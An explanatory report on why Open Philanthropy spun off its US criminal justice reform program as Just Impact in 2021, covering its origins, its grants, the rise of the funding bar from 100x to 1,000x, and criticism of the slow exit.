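# Open Philanthropy's 2021 spin-off of its criminal justice reform program as Just Impact

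## What did Open Philanthropy announce, and what was the program it gave up?

On November 16, 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, announced that it would stop running its own program on criminal justice reform in the United States. The program's staff, Chloe Cockburn and Jesse Rothman, moved to a new organization, Just Impact, which Open Philanthropy gave about $50 million in starting funds. Over the previous six years, the program had made grants to groups trying to reduce the number of people in prisons and jails without making the public less safe.

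Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former *Wall Street Journal* reporter. The couple started a foundation, Good Ventures, in 2011 and soon teamed up with GiveWell, which looks for the charities where a donation does the most good per dollar. The ones it ranks highest, the GiveWell top charities, work in global health, for example by distributing bednets against malaria. The couple's joint project with GiveWell began as GiveWell Labs, became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 and started operating independently in 2017. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

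By 2021 Open Philanthropy had separated its giving for the long-term future from a portfolio it called Global Health and Wellbeing. The criminal justice program was part of Global Health and Wellbeing, so it drew on the same pool of money as work on malaria. Comparing such different grants requires a common unit. Two that come up often in this report are the QALY, a year of healthy life gained, and the DALY, a year of healthy life lost.

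### Why criminal justice

Open Philanthropy took up criminal justice reform because political support for it seemed to be growing. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Our Writeup on Criminal Justice Reform* (2014) that several people had told him states were short of money, crime was low, and conservatives were warming to an issue long associated with progressives. These conditions might have created a "unique moment" that might not last. Karnofsky conceded that some other causes had higher humanitarian stakes and that some had fewer funders, but they generally lacked a similar opportunity.

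In a footnote, Karnofsky argued that the window made the chance of influencing policy unusually high, that a policy change would do people a lot of good, and that few philanthropists were funding the approaches he liked, so extra money could make a difference. If all of this held, advocacy could be cost-effective, though he added that cost-effectiveness is particularly hard to estimate for policy work. Later in 2014, in *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas*, he compared causes by their importance, tractability and crowdedness, and judged criminal justice reform the most promising of those with a window of opportunity, ahead of marijuana policy, same-sex marriage and surveillance.

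Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform* (2014), the full report behind Karnofsky's May post, estimated that about 2.2 million people were in American prisons and jails in 2012, or 707 for every 100,000 residents. Only the Seychelles had a higher rate. More than two dozen states had passed reform packages since 2007. Staff guessed that cutting prison populations by 10% without harming public safety was a reasonable near-term goal, but they said they were very uncertain how much good a given sum of money would do.

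They were first drawn to fairly technocratic ideas. They admired Mark Kleiman, a professor of public policy who argued that short, certain punishments deter better than long, erratic ones, and who wanted to use cheap GPS ankle monitors so that some prisoners could go home sooner. By the autumn the plans had widened. After talking with between 100 and 200 experts, the staff prepared a planning document, Open Philanthropy's *Criminal justice reform* (2014), for a meeting in November 2014. They proposed to spend $5 million to $30 million a year on changing how prosecutors behave, building up reform organizations, campaigning against mass incarceration and researching crime prevention. Moskovitz and Tuna had already funded one campaign that year, for California's Proposition 47, a ballot measure that turned several low-level felonies into misdemeanors. Among the document's few reservations, the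 staff wrote that prosecutors clearly mattered but that it was very unclear whether a funder could change their conduct.

### The bet on Cockburn

Karnofsky (2015) argued in *Open Philanthropy Project Update* that criminal justice reform needed a specialist because there were so many organizations to choose from and so many states and localities where policy could change. Land use reform, by contrast, had too few organizations to keep a full-time employee busy. In June 2015, Karnofsky (2015) announced in *Incoming Program Officer for Criminal Justice Reform* that the specialist would be Chloe Cockburn. At the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), she had run the national office's support for state affiliates in its Campaign to End Mass Incarceration. She joined Open Philanthropy at the end of August as its first senior hire devoted to a single cause.

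GiveWell's *The process of hiring our first cause-specific Program Officer* (2015) gives an unusually open account of Cockburn's hiring. The stakes were higher than for any grant up to then, since she would be recommending $5 million or more a year. She had applied by emailing a resume. Interviewers asked candidates what they would fund, then pressed them on whatever they had left out. Candidates often had a concrete plan for one kind of work, such as ballot initiatives, but little to say about the rest. Cockburn had thought about many parts of the field, and her memos stood out for their clarity. GiveWell then spoke to eight references and paid her for ten hours of trial work, which included responding to a paper arguing that longer sentences could be worth their cost for a fairly broad class of crimes.

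GiveWell also published its reservations about Cockburn. The largest was that it had little evidence of her political judgment, because it could not tell how much the ACLU's work had achieved. It also thought that, once the researcher David Roodman had finished reviewing the evidence for Open Philanthropy, she might turn out to believe in a weaker link between incarceration and public safety than GiveWell did. (Roodman eventually found that at typical margins in the United States, more incarceration has no net effect on crime, which greatly weakened that concern.) GiveWell described as minor its concern that she was probably less quantitatively inclined than most of its employees.

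GiveWell planned to trust Cockburn more over time. Alexander Berger, one of two senior staff who would work closely with her at first, would spot-check her reasoning without trying to verify all of it. GiveWell hoped the grants would eventually depend less on its own view of the details and more on "the bet we're making on Chloe."

### What the program funded

Cockburn's strategy dates from spring 2016 and changed less than she had expected. In the last version, Open Philanthropy's *Criminal Justice Reform Strategy* (updated December 2019), she and her team described mass incarceration as a political problem that needed political solutions. Most prisoners are in state custody, so most of the work had to happen in states and counties. The strategy focused especially on prosecutors. Cockburn was persuaded by John Pfaff's research, which attributes most of the growth in incarceration to there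 being more prosecutors and to their charging many cases as felonies that they would once have charged as misdemeanors.

The team thought that, in the political climate of the time, legislation could reduce a state's incarceration by at most about 25% over ten years. Larger reductions would require a constituency of people who had been to prison, crime victims, and the families and neighbors of both, which did not yet exist in most of the country. Partly for that reason, Cockburn funded organizing and leadership training among these groups, as well as policy campaigns and pressure on prosecutors. She also funded projects in restorative justice, where the person who did harm answers to the person harmed and tries to repair the harm. She preferred to give general support and let grantees choose their own policies.

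The team left aside police reform, the death penalty, prison conditions and most research. It had also lost its early enthusiasm for electronic monitoring. The 2014 report recommended it, but the 2019 strategy warned that careless bail reform could end in mass surveillance of people awaiting trial. Where possible, staff made a rough estimate of a grant's expected benefit. They valued each year in prison averted at $50,000 and each year in jail averted at $100,000, and looked for a return of at least a hundred times the money spent.

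One of the program's first large commitments was to the campaign to close Rikers Island, New York City's jail complex. Open Philanthropy recommended $900,000 for JustLeadershipUSA, the group behind the campaign, and followed it in December 2016 with $4 million over two years. By then, Cockburn was pleased with the group's hiring and media presence. For the work on prosecutors, Open Philanthropy provided $1.5 million over two years to launch Fair and Just Prosecution, which advises newly elected prosecutors who want to change how their offices work.

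The Alliance for Safety and Justice shows how far a grantee could grow with this support. It aimed to repeat in other states what its parent organization had done in California, where a sister group ran the Proposition 47 campaign. *Supporting the Launch of the Alliance for Safety and Justice* (Toner, 2016) reports that California's prison and jail population fell by an estimated 13,000 in the year after the measure passed. Open Philanthropy gave the Alliance $1.75 million to start, and Tuna personally gave $250,000 to its sister organization for political work. According to Open Philanthropy's *Alliance for Safety and Justice*, the last support came in December 2019 and totaled $10 million, paid in decreasing amounts over three years to give the group time to find other major donors.

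### The announcement of November 16, 2021

Zachary Robinson and Alexander Berger signed the announcement. Berger, who had helped supervise Cockburn in her first months, is now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. Robinson was responsible for investigating the seed grant. Cockburn, the subject of the post, did not write it.

In *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, Robinson and Berger (2021) announced that the program was becoming independent after hundreds of grants worth more than $130 million. They said Cockburn was moving to Just Impact, an advisory group and fund that aims to build the power of leaders directly affected by the justice system, along with Rothman, who had joined as a program associate by April 2019. Open Philanthropy was providing approximately $50 million in seed funding over three and a half years.

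Open Philanthropy said it was moving money away from criminal justice reform because GiveWell's top charities could absorb large sums at higher cost-effectiveness than it could achieve in many programs that benefit citizens of wealthy countries, including this one. It had made this comparison publicly in 2019, when it tentatively raised its funding bar for new programs from 100x to 1,000x. Future grants from Global Health and Wellbeing would therefore go further toward saving and improving lives abroad, for example through bednets in sub-Saharan Africa and work on air pollution in South Asia.

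Open Philanthropy's other reasons were for making its exit a spin-off, which it had been discussing internally for more than a year. Robinson and Berger wrote that the team's work had impressed them. They credited it with changing what the field worked on, bringing in other large donors and helping to secure "some notable wins," which they did not list. They preferred to help the team continue elsewhere and hoped that other donors would join in. Cockburn had been advising such donors for several years, so they saw an independent organization as a natural next step that would also give her more freedom to pursue her own strategy. The seed grant was meant to preserve the program's successes and support it through the transition. Open Philanthropy would keep reviewing how much support to give and might give more later.

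Robinson and Berger also justified the spin-off as a "valuable experiment" for Open Philanthropy itself. They could imagine it one day focusing on choosing causes and incubating programs, then regularly spinning off the mature ones. They called criminal justice reform "an important, valuable, and broadly underfunded cause" and the Just Impact team a strong bet for donors who cared about it. Cockburn became the new organization's founder and chief executive.

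### How much money

Published totals for the program range from $130 million to more than $200 million, mostly because some include the seed grant and others don't. Robinson and Berger's "more than $130 million over six years" covers the grants made before the spin-off. Nuño Sempere's *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022) counted $199,574,123 from 2013 to 2021, including the seed grant. Open Philanthropy's website showed $138.8 million at the time, and Sempere guessed that it lagged behind the grants database. Open Philanthropy's retrospective page on the program, *Criminal Justice Reform*, now lists "$200+ million" and more than 390 grants.

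Open Philanthropy gives the seed grant as $52,000,000 on the grant's own page, with a note that the amount changed in May 2024, and as $52,873,863 in its list of grants. The note suggests that the announcement's $50 million was a fair round figure at the time and that the amount was revised later.

Without the seed grant, Sempere's total is between $147 million and $150 million, depending on which size of the grant he counted. That is somewhat higher than $130 million, but the published figure was "more than" $130 million, and Sempere began his count two years before Cockburn arrived. The list of grants also has two dozen smaller awards next to the one to Just Impact, worth about $11.9 million together, and Robinson and Berger may not have counted all of them. A reasonable reading is that Open Philanthropy gave a little under $150 million to other organizations, at an average of less than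 $400,000 a grant, and then about $53 million to Just Impact.

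## Why did criminal justice reform no longer clear the funding bar?

Open Philanthropy's funding bar rose about tenfold in 2019 because GiveWell kept finding more places to spend money well. A year later, Cockburn estimated her criminal justice program's cost-effectiveness at about 250x, which was above the old bar of 100x but only about a quarter of the new bar of roughly 1,000x.

### Where 100x came from

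Open Philanthropy's original bar was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash with no conditions attached to people in extreme poverty. In 2015 Open Philanthropy's staff expected that they could give away very large sums this way at any point in the next couple of decades, so a grant that did less good per dollar than GiveDirectly seemed unlikely to be worth making. They said this would be a fairly high bar for criminal justice reform, for example, because its benefits go mainly to Americans.

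Alexander Berger explained the arithmetic in *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat*, which Open Philanthropy published in July 2019. The arithmetic assumes that wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, so doubling anyone's income does the same amount of good, and a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income.

Income in the United States averaged a little over $34,000 per person per year. GiveDirectly's recipients had $0.79 a day, or about $290 a year. So $34,000 could double one American's income for a year. If GiveDirectly got the money instead, about 10% would go on overhead, and the rest would double the incomes of

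$34,000 × 0.9 ÷ $290 ≈ 106 people.

Berger rounded this to 100. In these units, giving $1,000 to a random American scores 1x and giving it to GiveDirectly scores 100x. A $1 million campaign that saves the government $100 million also scores 100x. When a grant improves health or quality of life, staff first put a dollar value on the improvement.

Berger thought calculations like this could contain large mistakes, but that the global inequality behind them was not in doubt. The result still depends heavily on the choice of a logarithm, and he acknowledged credible arguments that it puts too much or too little weight on income at the high end. If the value of an extra dollar fell only with the square root of income, cash transfers would score about 10x.

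### From 100x to 1,000x

In 2015 it looked as if GiveWell might run out of charities that were more cost-effective than cash transfers. It had three, which it rated at 5 to 10 times as cost-effective as cash, and together they could use about $145 million more in the short term. By the end of 2018 it had seven, rated at about 5 to 15 times cash, with room for $290 million. The main remaining gaps were at about 8 times cash. Since cash is 100x, 5 to 15 times cash is 500x to 1,500x, which Berger approximated as 1,000x.

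The bar moves because it depends on what else the money could do. A grant at 300x is a good use of money if the alternative is giving cash at 100x, but a poor one if a charity at 1,000x still needs money.

Berger also asked whether a program ten times better than cash, and able to absorb large sums, was too good to be true. He looked at five compilations of cost-effectiveness estimates, covering American social policy, British public health and health in poor countries. The estimates varied so much that moving up one standard deviation multiplied cost-effectiveness by 5 to 10. Some of that variation is measurement error. But if error made up no more than half the variance, and the average program was within a few times cash, the best programs could well be 5 to 15 times better than cash. The same data made him more skeptical of claims of 100 times cash. He also noted that a bednet costs about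 $5 per person, deworming $1 or less and a cash transfer $250.

A bar of 1,000x is especially hard to reach with work that benefits people in rich countries. A campaign to raise ordinary Americans' incomes has to produce $1,000 for every dollar spent. A campaign to raise the incomes of people as poor as GiveDirectly's recipients has to produce only about $10, because each dollar they gain counts 100 times as much. Berger tentatively concluded that advocacy or research that benefits only people in wealthy countries might not offer enough leverage. He still expected some advocacy and research to beat GiveWell's top charities, perhaps work aimed at helping the global poor.

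### What a criminal justice grant had to achieve

The program valued averting a year in prison at $50,000, the same value that Open Philanthropy put on averting a DALY until November 2021. In effect, the program treated a year in prison as being as bad as losing a year of healthy life, and a year in jail as twice as bad.

In the program's formula, which Sempere quotes, the hundredfold return had to remain after deductions for doubts about causation and implementation, and for credit that belonged to others. Before those deductions, a grant of $1 million has to achieve the following:

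| Score | Total benefit | Prison-years averted | or jail-years averted | Cost per prison-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | $100 million | 2,000 | 1,000 | $500 |
| 250x | $250 million | 5,000 | 2,500 | $200 |
| 1,000x | $1 billion | 20,000 | 10,000 | $50 |

The deductions can be large. Suppose a $1 million campaign has a 10% chance of causing a reform that would not otherwise happen. To reach 1,000x, the reform would have to avert 200,000 prison-years. For scale, California's prison and jail population fell by about 13,000 after Proposition 47. If a reduction of that size lasted, and a year in jail counted as much as a year in prison, it would reach 200,000 in about 15 years. Reaching 100x would take a year and a half. So an advocacy grant could clear the new bar, but it needed a real chance of causing a very large and lasting reform.

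### Cockburn's 250x

In a 2020 video interview, which Sempere partly transcribed, Cockburn said that "with a lot of hedging and assumptions and guessing," she thought the program could show that it was at around 250x, compared with something like 1,000x for GiveWell.

She believed the true figure was closer to 1,000x than she had been able to show. She said the estimate left a lot out and valued a year in jail at $100,000, when an empty jail bed might be worth $250,000. She also thought the political moment was unusually good and might not last, whereas deworming had been very important ten years earlier and still would be in ten years.

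The higher value for jail would not have been enough to clear the bar, because even if all the program's benefits had come from jails, the estimate would have risen from 250x to 625x. The argument from timing is harder to judge. A good political moment makes a campaign more likely to succeed, but an estimate of the campaign's value should already include its chance of success, so adding the moment separately would count it twice. The remaining argument is that the estimate omitted some benefits, but she gave no figure for them. She also said that people who wanted to be as certain as possible of helping should probably still give to deworming.

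### The review of 33 grants

Most of Open Philanthropy's other grants to help people alive today also fell short of 1,000x, at least by the estimates of the staff who proposed them. Between 2015 and mid-2019, it made roughly 300 grants, worth almost $200 million, in criminal justice, immigration policy, land use, macroeconomic policy and scientific research. For the 2019 post, Open Philanthropy reviewed the largest of these and found 33, worth $73 million, for which the investigator had made a back-of-the-envelope calculation beforehand.

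All 33 grants scored at least 100x, which was the condition for making a grant. Only eight, worth about $32 million, reached 1,000x. More than half of that money was one grant to Target Malaria, a research project that aims to control malaria by genetically modifying mosquitoes.

The review combined several fields and Berger did not report them separately, so none of these results are for criminal justice alone. The grant that dominates the top group was for malaria research.

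Berger also thought the estimates were probably too high. Program officers made them for grants they already wanted to recommend, and even an honest grantmaker is likely to be generous to their own proposals. Many of the calculations did not account for the usual diminishing returns to funding a grantee, delays before benefits arrived, or the possibility that the research behind a policy would not replicate. They also used contested numbers at face value, including the cost of a prison-year and the stated chance that a grantee's work would change a policy. GiveWell handled these issues far more carefully in its models.

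If Cockburn's figure had the same faults, the gap was larger than it looked. On the other hand, GiveWell counts some indirect benefits that Open Philanthropy's rough estimates usually left out, such as the higher incomes that follow from better health.

### The case for continuing

Berger gave several reasons, some of them moral, why the work might still be worth funding. Valuing income logarithmically and all lives equally strongly favors helping the global poor. But many people think the value of an extra dollar falls more slowly with income than the logarithm implies, or would put a higher dollar value on saving a life in a rich country. Many also think we owe more to our neighbors and fellow citizens. Any of these views would make work in the United States look better, though Open Philanthropy had historically been skeptical of special obligations to fellow citizens.

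Another reason was that a few very large successes might make up for the other grants. The average of the 33 estimates, weighted by grant size, was slightly above 1,000x, even though three quarters of the grants were below it. But Berger's example was one or two big science grants being ten times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and he thought most grants were noticeably less likely to succeed on that scale. For policy work, he suggested that reforms might reach a tipping point, after which further changes would come faster. That could apply to criminal justice, but he did not estimate how likely it was.

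He also defended the spending as an experiment. Open Philanthropy had given about $100 million to American policy and $100 million to science, compared with about $300 million to GiveWell's recommendations. He thought the organization would learn less about philanthropy if it worked only on top charities, animals and the long-term future. Policy work also had relatively short feedback loops, so outsiders could more easily see whether the grants were working. These are good reasons to try a field, but weaker reasons to stay in it after several years, when much of the learning has already happened.

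In 2019, Berger left the matter undecided. He planned to keep funding roughly level while Open Philanthropy built up its ability to evaluate its own impact, and he promised that any exit would be gradual.

### The November 2021 revision

Peter Favaloro and Berger revised the framework in the month of the spin-off, in Open Philanthropy's *Technical Updates to Our Global Health and Wellbeing Cause Prioritization Framework*. By then the unit was a dollar given to someone with an income of $50,000, roughly American GDP per person when Open Philanthropy adopted it. Cash transfers would come to about 155x on that baseline, using the recipients' income from the 2019 post, so the 100x figure was a rough estimate.

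The main change doubled the value of a DALY averted, from $50,000 to $100,000. Berger recalled choosing the old figure partly because it was common in older health economics. He had also thought that a value well above GDP per person made no sense, since it implied that more was at stake than the whole economy could pay for. He now considered that reasoning a mistake. In a survey commissioned by GiveWell, poor rural families in Kenya and Ghana valued an extra year of life at 2.1 to 3.8 years of income.

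About half the good done by a typical dollar to GiveWell's top charities comes from preventing deaths, so the new values raised their score by about 25%, which by itself would have lifted the bar to around 1,300x. But Open Philanthropy had become richer, and it expected GiveWell's charities to receive about twice as much money as it had foreseen in 2019. Extra money goes to opportunities where each dollar does less good, which lowers the bar. The changes roughly canceled out, and the bar stayed at about 1,000x.

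Under the new values, Cockburn's 250x estimate for the criminal justice program would have become 500x, half the bar, if a prison-year still counted as one DALY and the value of a jail-year also doubled. In an appendix, Favaloro and Berger wrote that a DALY in a rich country might be worth from $100,000 to $300,000 in their units. The top of that range would take the program to 1,500x, but it would also mean valuing a year of an American's life at three times a year of a Kenyan's. Someone who rejects that valuation would need to identify other benefits for the program to reach the bar.

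The estimates are uncertain enough that the program might have been above the bar. Favaloro and Berger were not very confident that the bar, or the estimates they compared with it, were within a factor of two of correct. If the bar were double what it should be and Cockburn's estimate half what it should be, the gap would disappear. But Favaloro and Berger also thought they should probably hold their own rough estimates to a somewhat higher bar than GiveWell's careful ones, which would widen the gap.

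In its plans for 2022 giving to GiveWell's recommendations, Open Philanthropy (2022) raised the bar to roughly 1,100x to 1,200x. It did so because it had less money and more good opportunities to fund. A fall in the stock market had cut its available assets by about 40% since the end of 2021, and GiveWell was on track to find at least $600 million of opportunities at least 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, compared with the $430 million or so that Open Philanthropy had expected. At the program's original value for a prison-year, a grant could now cost at most about $42 to $45 per prison-year averted and still meet the bar.

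### Worldview diversification and the "peace pact"

Open Philanthropy did not hold all its giving to this bar. For farm animal welfare and the far future, it practiced worldview diversification, which means dividing money among sets of moral and factual assumptions that are hard to compare, instead of giving it all to the set that looks best. People who disagree about how much a chicken's suffering matters will rank the same grants very differently, even with better data on bednets.

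Karnofsky explained the practice in a 2016 post that Sempere quotes. He wrote that Open Philanthropy tended to fund each cause until returns were strongly diminishing, or were "clearly worse than what we could achieve by reallocating the resources." Comparing causes was therefore part of the idea from early on. Sempere reads the post as saying that diversification comes close to maximizing expected value when the last dollar does about as much good in each cause.

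By 2019 Open Philanthropy no longer formally applied the cash benchmark to work for animals or future generations, but it used the benchmark for work that helps people alive today. Berger still suggested then that Open Philanthropy might diversify by giving some weight to moral views that favor American causes. By November 2021, he and Favaloro were using a single bar for all of Global Health and Wellbeing's work to help people. They reasoned that if programs have different bars, a funder can do more good by moving money to those with higher bars. They left open whether to recognize several worldviews within the portfolio.

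Sempere had the "weak impression" that worldview diversification had started partly as a way to approximate expected value and had turned into "more of a peace pact between different cause areas." He argued that this pact discourages people from comparing causes, so money stays where it does less good. He wanted Open Philanthropy to check more often whether its assumptions still held and to rebalance regularly.

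The charge is mostly wrong about this program. Sempere himself noted that criminal justice was in the same portfolio as global health, so in theory it fell outside the diversification framework. Berger publicly compared the program with GiveWell's top charities in 2019, and the program came out worse. Cockburn repeated the comparison in public a year later. Robinson and Berger based the decision to move money elsewhere on that same comparison, not on worldview diversification.

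The charge fits the division of money between portfolios better, because they had no common bar. A larger share for Global Health and Wellbeing would have lowered its bar, but the increase would have had to be very large to save the program. Under Favaloro and Berger's model, doubling the money for GiveWell's recommendations lowers the value of the last dollar by only 23%. That money would have had to grow about fortyfold to bring the bar down from 1,000x to 250x.

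Sempere's claim about speed is better supported. In 2019, Berger gave several reasons for not acting at once, including that diversification might favor some American causes. Open Philanthropy kept making criminal justice grants for more than two years after he published the comparison.

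## Why did leaving take two years, and why create a new organization?

Open Philanthropy published its comparison with GiveWell's top charities in July 2019 and left criminal justice reform 28 months later. It had meant to evaluate its older programs before making big decisions about them, but the evaluation work stalled, and Open Philanthropy seems to have decided without it. It then chose a slow and fairly expensive exit because it wanted future grantees and staff to trust it, and because it hoped an independent Just Impact would raise money from other donors.

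### The evaluation that was meant to come first

In a 2019 post for Open Philanthropy, Berger wrote that the organization would build a team to evaluate its impact, apply the team's methods to past grants, and then decide whether to cut back any program. If it wound down a program, that program's main grantees would get ample warning and at least another year of funding. Berger said there were no current plans to do this. He knew that funders rarely discuss such doubts in public and that hearing them could be unnerving.

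Criminal justice was a good program to evaluate first, because it was several years old and aimed at fairly quick results. Early in 2020, Karnofsky reported "hints of impact" in criminal justice and farm animal welfare in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020*. Open Philanthropy had hoped to know much more by then about what one or two of its portfolios had achieved. Staff had finished one major case study and were working on several smaller ones. They kept these internal because many drew on frank conversations with grantees and others in the field. Karnofsky did not say which program the major study covered.

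The staff had picked cases where they thought Open Philanthropy's money had plausibly made a big difference. Studying likely successes is a reasonable way to begin, but it can't show how good a program's average grant is, which a comparison with bednets requires. Karnofsky thought they were getting clearer about how the criminal justice grants had performed, but they still had no reliable process they could repeat for other grants. He hoped to have one within a year.

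That did not happen. A year later, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" impact evaluation because of personnel changes and because it now cared more about finding new causes. He expected no significant progress on it in 2021.

Karnofsky reported no finished evaluation of the criminal justice program in either review, and Robinson and Berger cited none when they announced the exit. They praised the team's results, so they had formed some view of them, perhaps partly from the internal case studies. But they gave the 2019 comparison as their reason for moving the money.

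An evaluation might not have changed the decision, since it would have had to find the program about four times as cost-effective as Cockburn had been able to show. But if such a result was unlikely, Open Philanthropy had little reason to wait for an evaluation.

### What happened in the meantime

While the evaluation work slowed, Berger was building a team to look for large opportunities to help people alive today that would beat GiveWell's top charities. As Karnofsky reported, Berger hired two research fellows: Peter Favaloro, who later revised the funding bar with him, and Zachary Robinson, who later investigated the Just Impact grant. In 2020 the team began looking into air quality in South Asia, research on global health, and education in low-income countries.

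This may explain part of the delay, since a program is easier to close once it has a replacement. But Open Philanthropy did not have to wait for a new program to redirect the money, because GiveWell's top charities already had room for more than eleven times what the criminal justice program spent in a year.

Robinson and Berger wrote that internal discussions about a different structure had gone on for more than a year, so they must have started by November 2020. Karnofsky still listed criminal justice reform among the areas where Open Philanthropy expected to keep making grants in 2021. That was accurate, but a grantee who read it would not have guessed that the program's future was under discussion. Open Philanthropy may have told its main grantees privately.

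Sempere offered some less flattering explanations. One was that firing people is hard, and especially awkward when the original bet was on one particular person. He also allowed that Open Philanthropy's leaders may have had more valuable things to do than work out where another $100 million should go. Ozzie Gooen, who had commented on a draft of Sempere's review, guessed that some key facts about the decision would never become public, because large organizations often make compromises for political or social reasons. These are plausible guesses by outsiders.

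Another commenter in the same discussion as Gooen said it is hard to know when to give up on political advocacy, because a failed campaign may mean that the cause is hopeless or that the next campaign is likelier to succeed. Donald Trump signed a limited federal reform, the First Step Act, at the end of 2018. In 2020, protests followed the killing of George Floyd, and Cockburn's list of recommended groups circulated widely and presumably moved a lot of money. Staff could reasonably have hoped at either point that larger reforms were close. The commenter had no inside information, but Cockburn did argue in 2020 that the moment was unusually good.

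### The case for a slow exit

Open Philanthropy defended the pace of its exit in a reply to Sempere on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people seeking the most effective ways to help others. The reply was on behalf of the whole organization. Aaron Gertler probably posted it, since he had handled Sempere's draft for Open Philanthropy and Sempere answered with an imaginary dialogue between "NS" and "AG." According to Gooen, Gertler had encouraged Sempere to publish the criticism for the sake of community discussion.

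Open Philanthropy argued for a "managed exit," a gradual one with notice and transitional funding. Some grantees had turned down larger grants because they feared that its priorities would suddenly change and they would have to fire staff and drop half-finished projects. Likewise, the program officers it wants to hire usually have other good options and may not take a job that could vanish along with the program. A sudden exit could also damage the field. Open Philanthropy weighed these concerns against the cost of spending more money below its funding bar while it left.

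It is a good argument, because a reputation for leaving carefully helps with every other program too, but it doesn't show how much to pay for that reputation. At Cockburn's estimate of 250x, $50 million for Just Impact does as much good as $12.5 million spent at the 1,000x bar. The seed grant therefore cost Open Philanthropy the equivalent of about $37.5 million in grants at that bar. If the estimate doubles to 500x, as it might under the health values of November 2021, the cost falls to $25 million. Either amount is a lot to pay for trust alone, so much of the case for the grant has to depend on Just Impact's ability to attract other donors.

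Open Philanthropy conceded that it could plausibly have earned the same trust by spending less money and more time and energy. At the time, it was struggling to hire fast enough to spend the money available, and it prioritized other projects that also needed staff. In 2019 it had a little over 40 employees and made 311 grants, by Karnofsky's count.

Sempere worried that such exits make it much more expensive for a funder to try out a new cause. A funder might hire someone to work on the cause, planning to continue only if it went well, and then have to spend tens of millions of dollars on farewell grants to stop. He doubted that Open Philanthropy would have agreed beforehand to $100 million in "exit grants."

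Part of the problem was that Open Philanthropy had no experience of telling people how long its support would last when it launched the criminal justice program. When it later launched programs on South Asian air quality and global aid policy, it said it expected to work on them for at least five years. This helps grantees and staff plan, and should make it easier to leave at the end of that period, though it makes leaving earlier harder.

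### Were the 2019 grants a parting gift?

Sempere reached $100 million by counting two farewells of about $50 million each, the Just Impact grant and a surge of grants in late 2019. In the months after Berger's post, Open Philanthropy published seven large multi-year grants:

| Grantee | Amount |
|---|---|
| Alliance for Safety and Justice | $10 million |
| The Justice Collaborative | $7.8 million |
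| Texas Organizing Project | $4.2 million |
| Impact Justice | $4 million |
| Essie Justice Group | $3 million |
| Color of Change Education Fund | $2.5 million |
| National Council for Incarcerated and Formerly Incarcerated Women and Girls | $2.25 million |

These come to almost $34 million. Sempere suspected that they were "golden parachutes," though he noticed that Open Philanthropy's published grants in other causes also rose that year.

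Open Philanthropy answered that the surge came from the way it records grants. If it promises a group $3 million in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, its website shows a $9 million grant in 2019, though the money comes out of each year's budget. Cockburn's budget stayed at about $25 million a year from 2017 to 2021, with unspent money rolling over. The program spent $24 million of its budget in 2019. Excluding the Just Impact grant, total grants over the five years matched the total budget.

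The published totals fit this account. Spending $25 million a year for five years comes to $125 million, and Sempere counts $147 million to $150 million without the seed grant. That leaves $22 million to $25 million for the years before 2017, which is plausible for a new program. So Open Philanthropy did not give the field an extra $50 million in 2019.

Sempere still wondered why Open Philanthropy had committed so much money in advance at that point. He said earlier criminal justice grants had not run for as many years, or not in such volume. In his imaginary dialogue, "AG" shrugs at this question because Sempere did not know what Open Philanthropy would say.

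Open Philanthropy meant its $10 million grant to the Alliance for Safety and Justice to be its last to that group. But its list of grants also shows new awards in 2021 to the National Council ($2 million), the Texas Organizing Project ($1.2 million) and Color of Change ($700,000), so 2019 was not the end of its support for those three groups. Open Philanthropy could also have been ending its support for the Alliance, a mature grantee, without planning to leave the field.

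Whatever the motive, the long commitments made a quick exit less useful. Spread evenly over three years, the seven grants would have used about $11 million a year, or 45% of the budget. If Open Philanthropy had decided to stop in early 2020, it would still have owed much of the next two years' money. It might have wanted to pay much of that anyway, because it had promised its main grantees at least a year of further funding.

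The accounting explanation also doesn't address the cost of the delay. At $25 million a year, the program spent roughly $58 million between Berger's post and the announcement. With the seed grant, the total is about $108 million, close to Sempere's figure for the money committed after the comparison. He was wrong that spending surged, but right that about half of the program's money came after July 2019.

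### Why not simply close the program?

Open Philanthropy could have ended the program with a last round of grants. The main advantage of a new organization was that it could raise money. Cockburn had advised other donors on more than $100 million of giving during her six years at Open Philanthropy, according to her biography in *2023 Family Philanthropy Leadership Retreat* (Stamerjohn, Tremillo and colleagues, 2023).

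In both of his annual reviews, Karnofsky called outreach to donors a low priority for Open Philanthropy as a whole. It did let program officers work with outside donors when they saw more good opportunities than their budgets could cover, especially in criminal justice and farm animal welfare. In 2019 it also agreed to allocate money on behalf of Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, initially about $5 million a year for work on the long-term future, but Karnofsky described close partnerships of this kind as rare. An independent Just Impact could make fundraising a central part of its work.

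Just Impact also had to raise money from other donors to keep grants at the old level. The seed grant came to about $14 million a year, compared with the program's old budget of $25 million, which left a gap of about $11 million a year before counting Just Impact's own running costs.

Open Philanthropy argued that money raised from other donors this way could lift a grant from below the bar to above it. If Just Impact's work scores 250x, then $50 million from Open Philanthropy and $150 million from others would do as much good as $50 million at 1,000x. At 500x, another $50 million would be enough. Both figures are optimistic because they leave out any good the other donors' money would otherwise have done. Some donors might have given it to a better cause, as one commenter pointed out, and others might have funded criminal justice reform on Cockburn's advice even if she had stayed at Open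 Philanthropy.

Greater autonomy also made sense for the team because it put political organizing first, while Open Philanthropy increasingly compared all its giving with funding malaria bednets. A commenter asked whether the team would lose something by no longer working alongside experts on other causes.

Just Impact was a limited test of regularly spinning off mature programs because Open Philanthropy no longer wanted to fund this program at the old level. Open Philanthropy could learn whether an experienced team can attract other donors, but little about whether independence improves a program that its funder still considers one of its best.

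### The Just Trust

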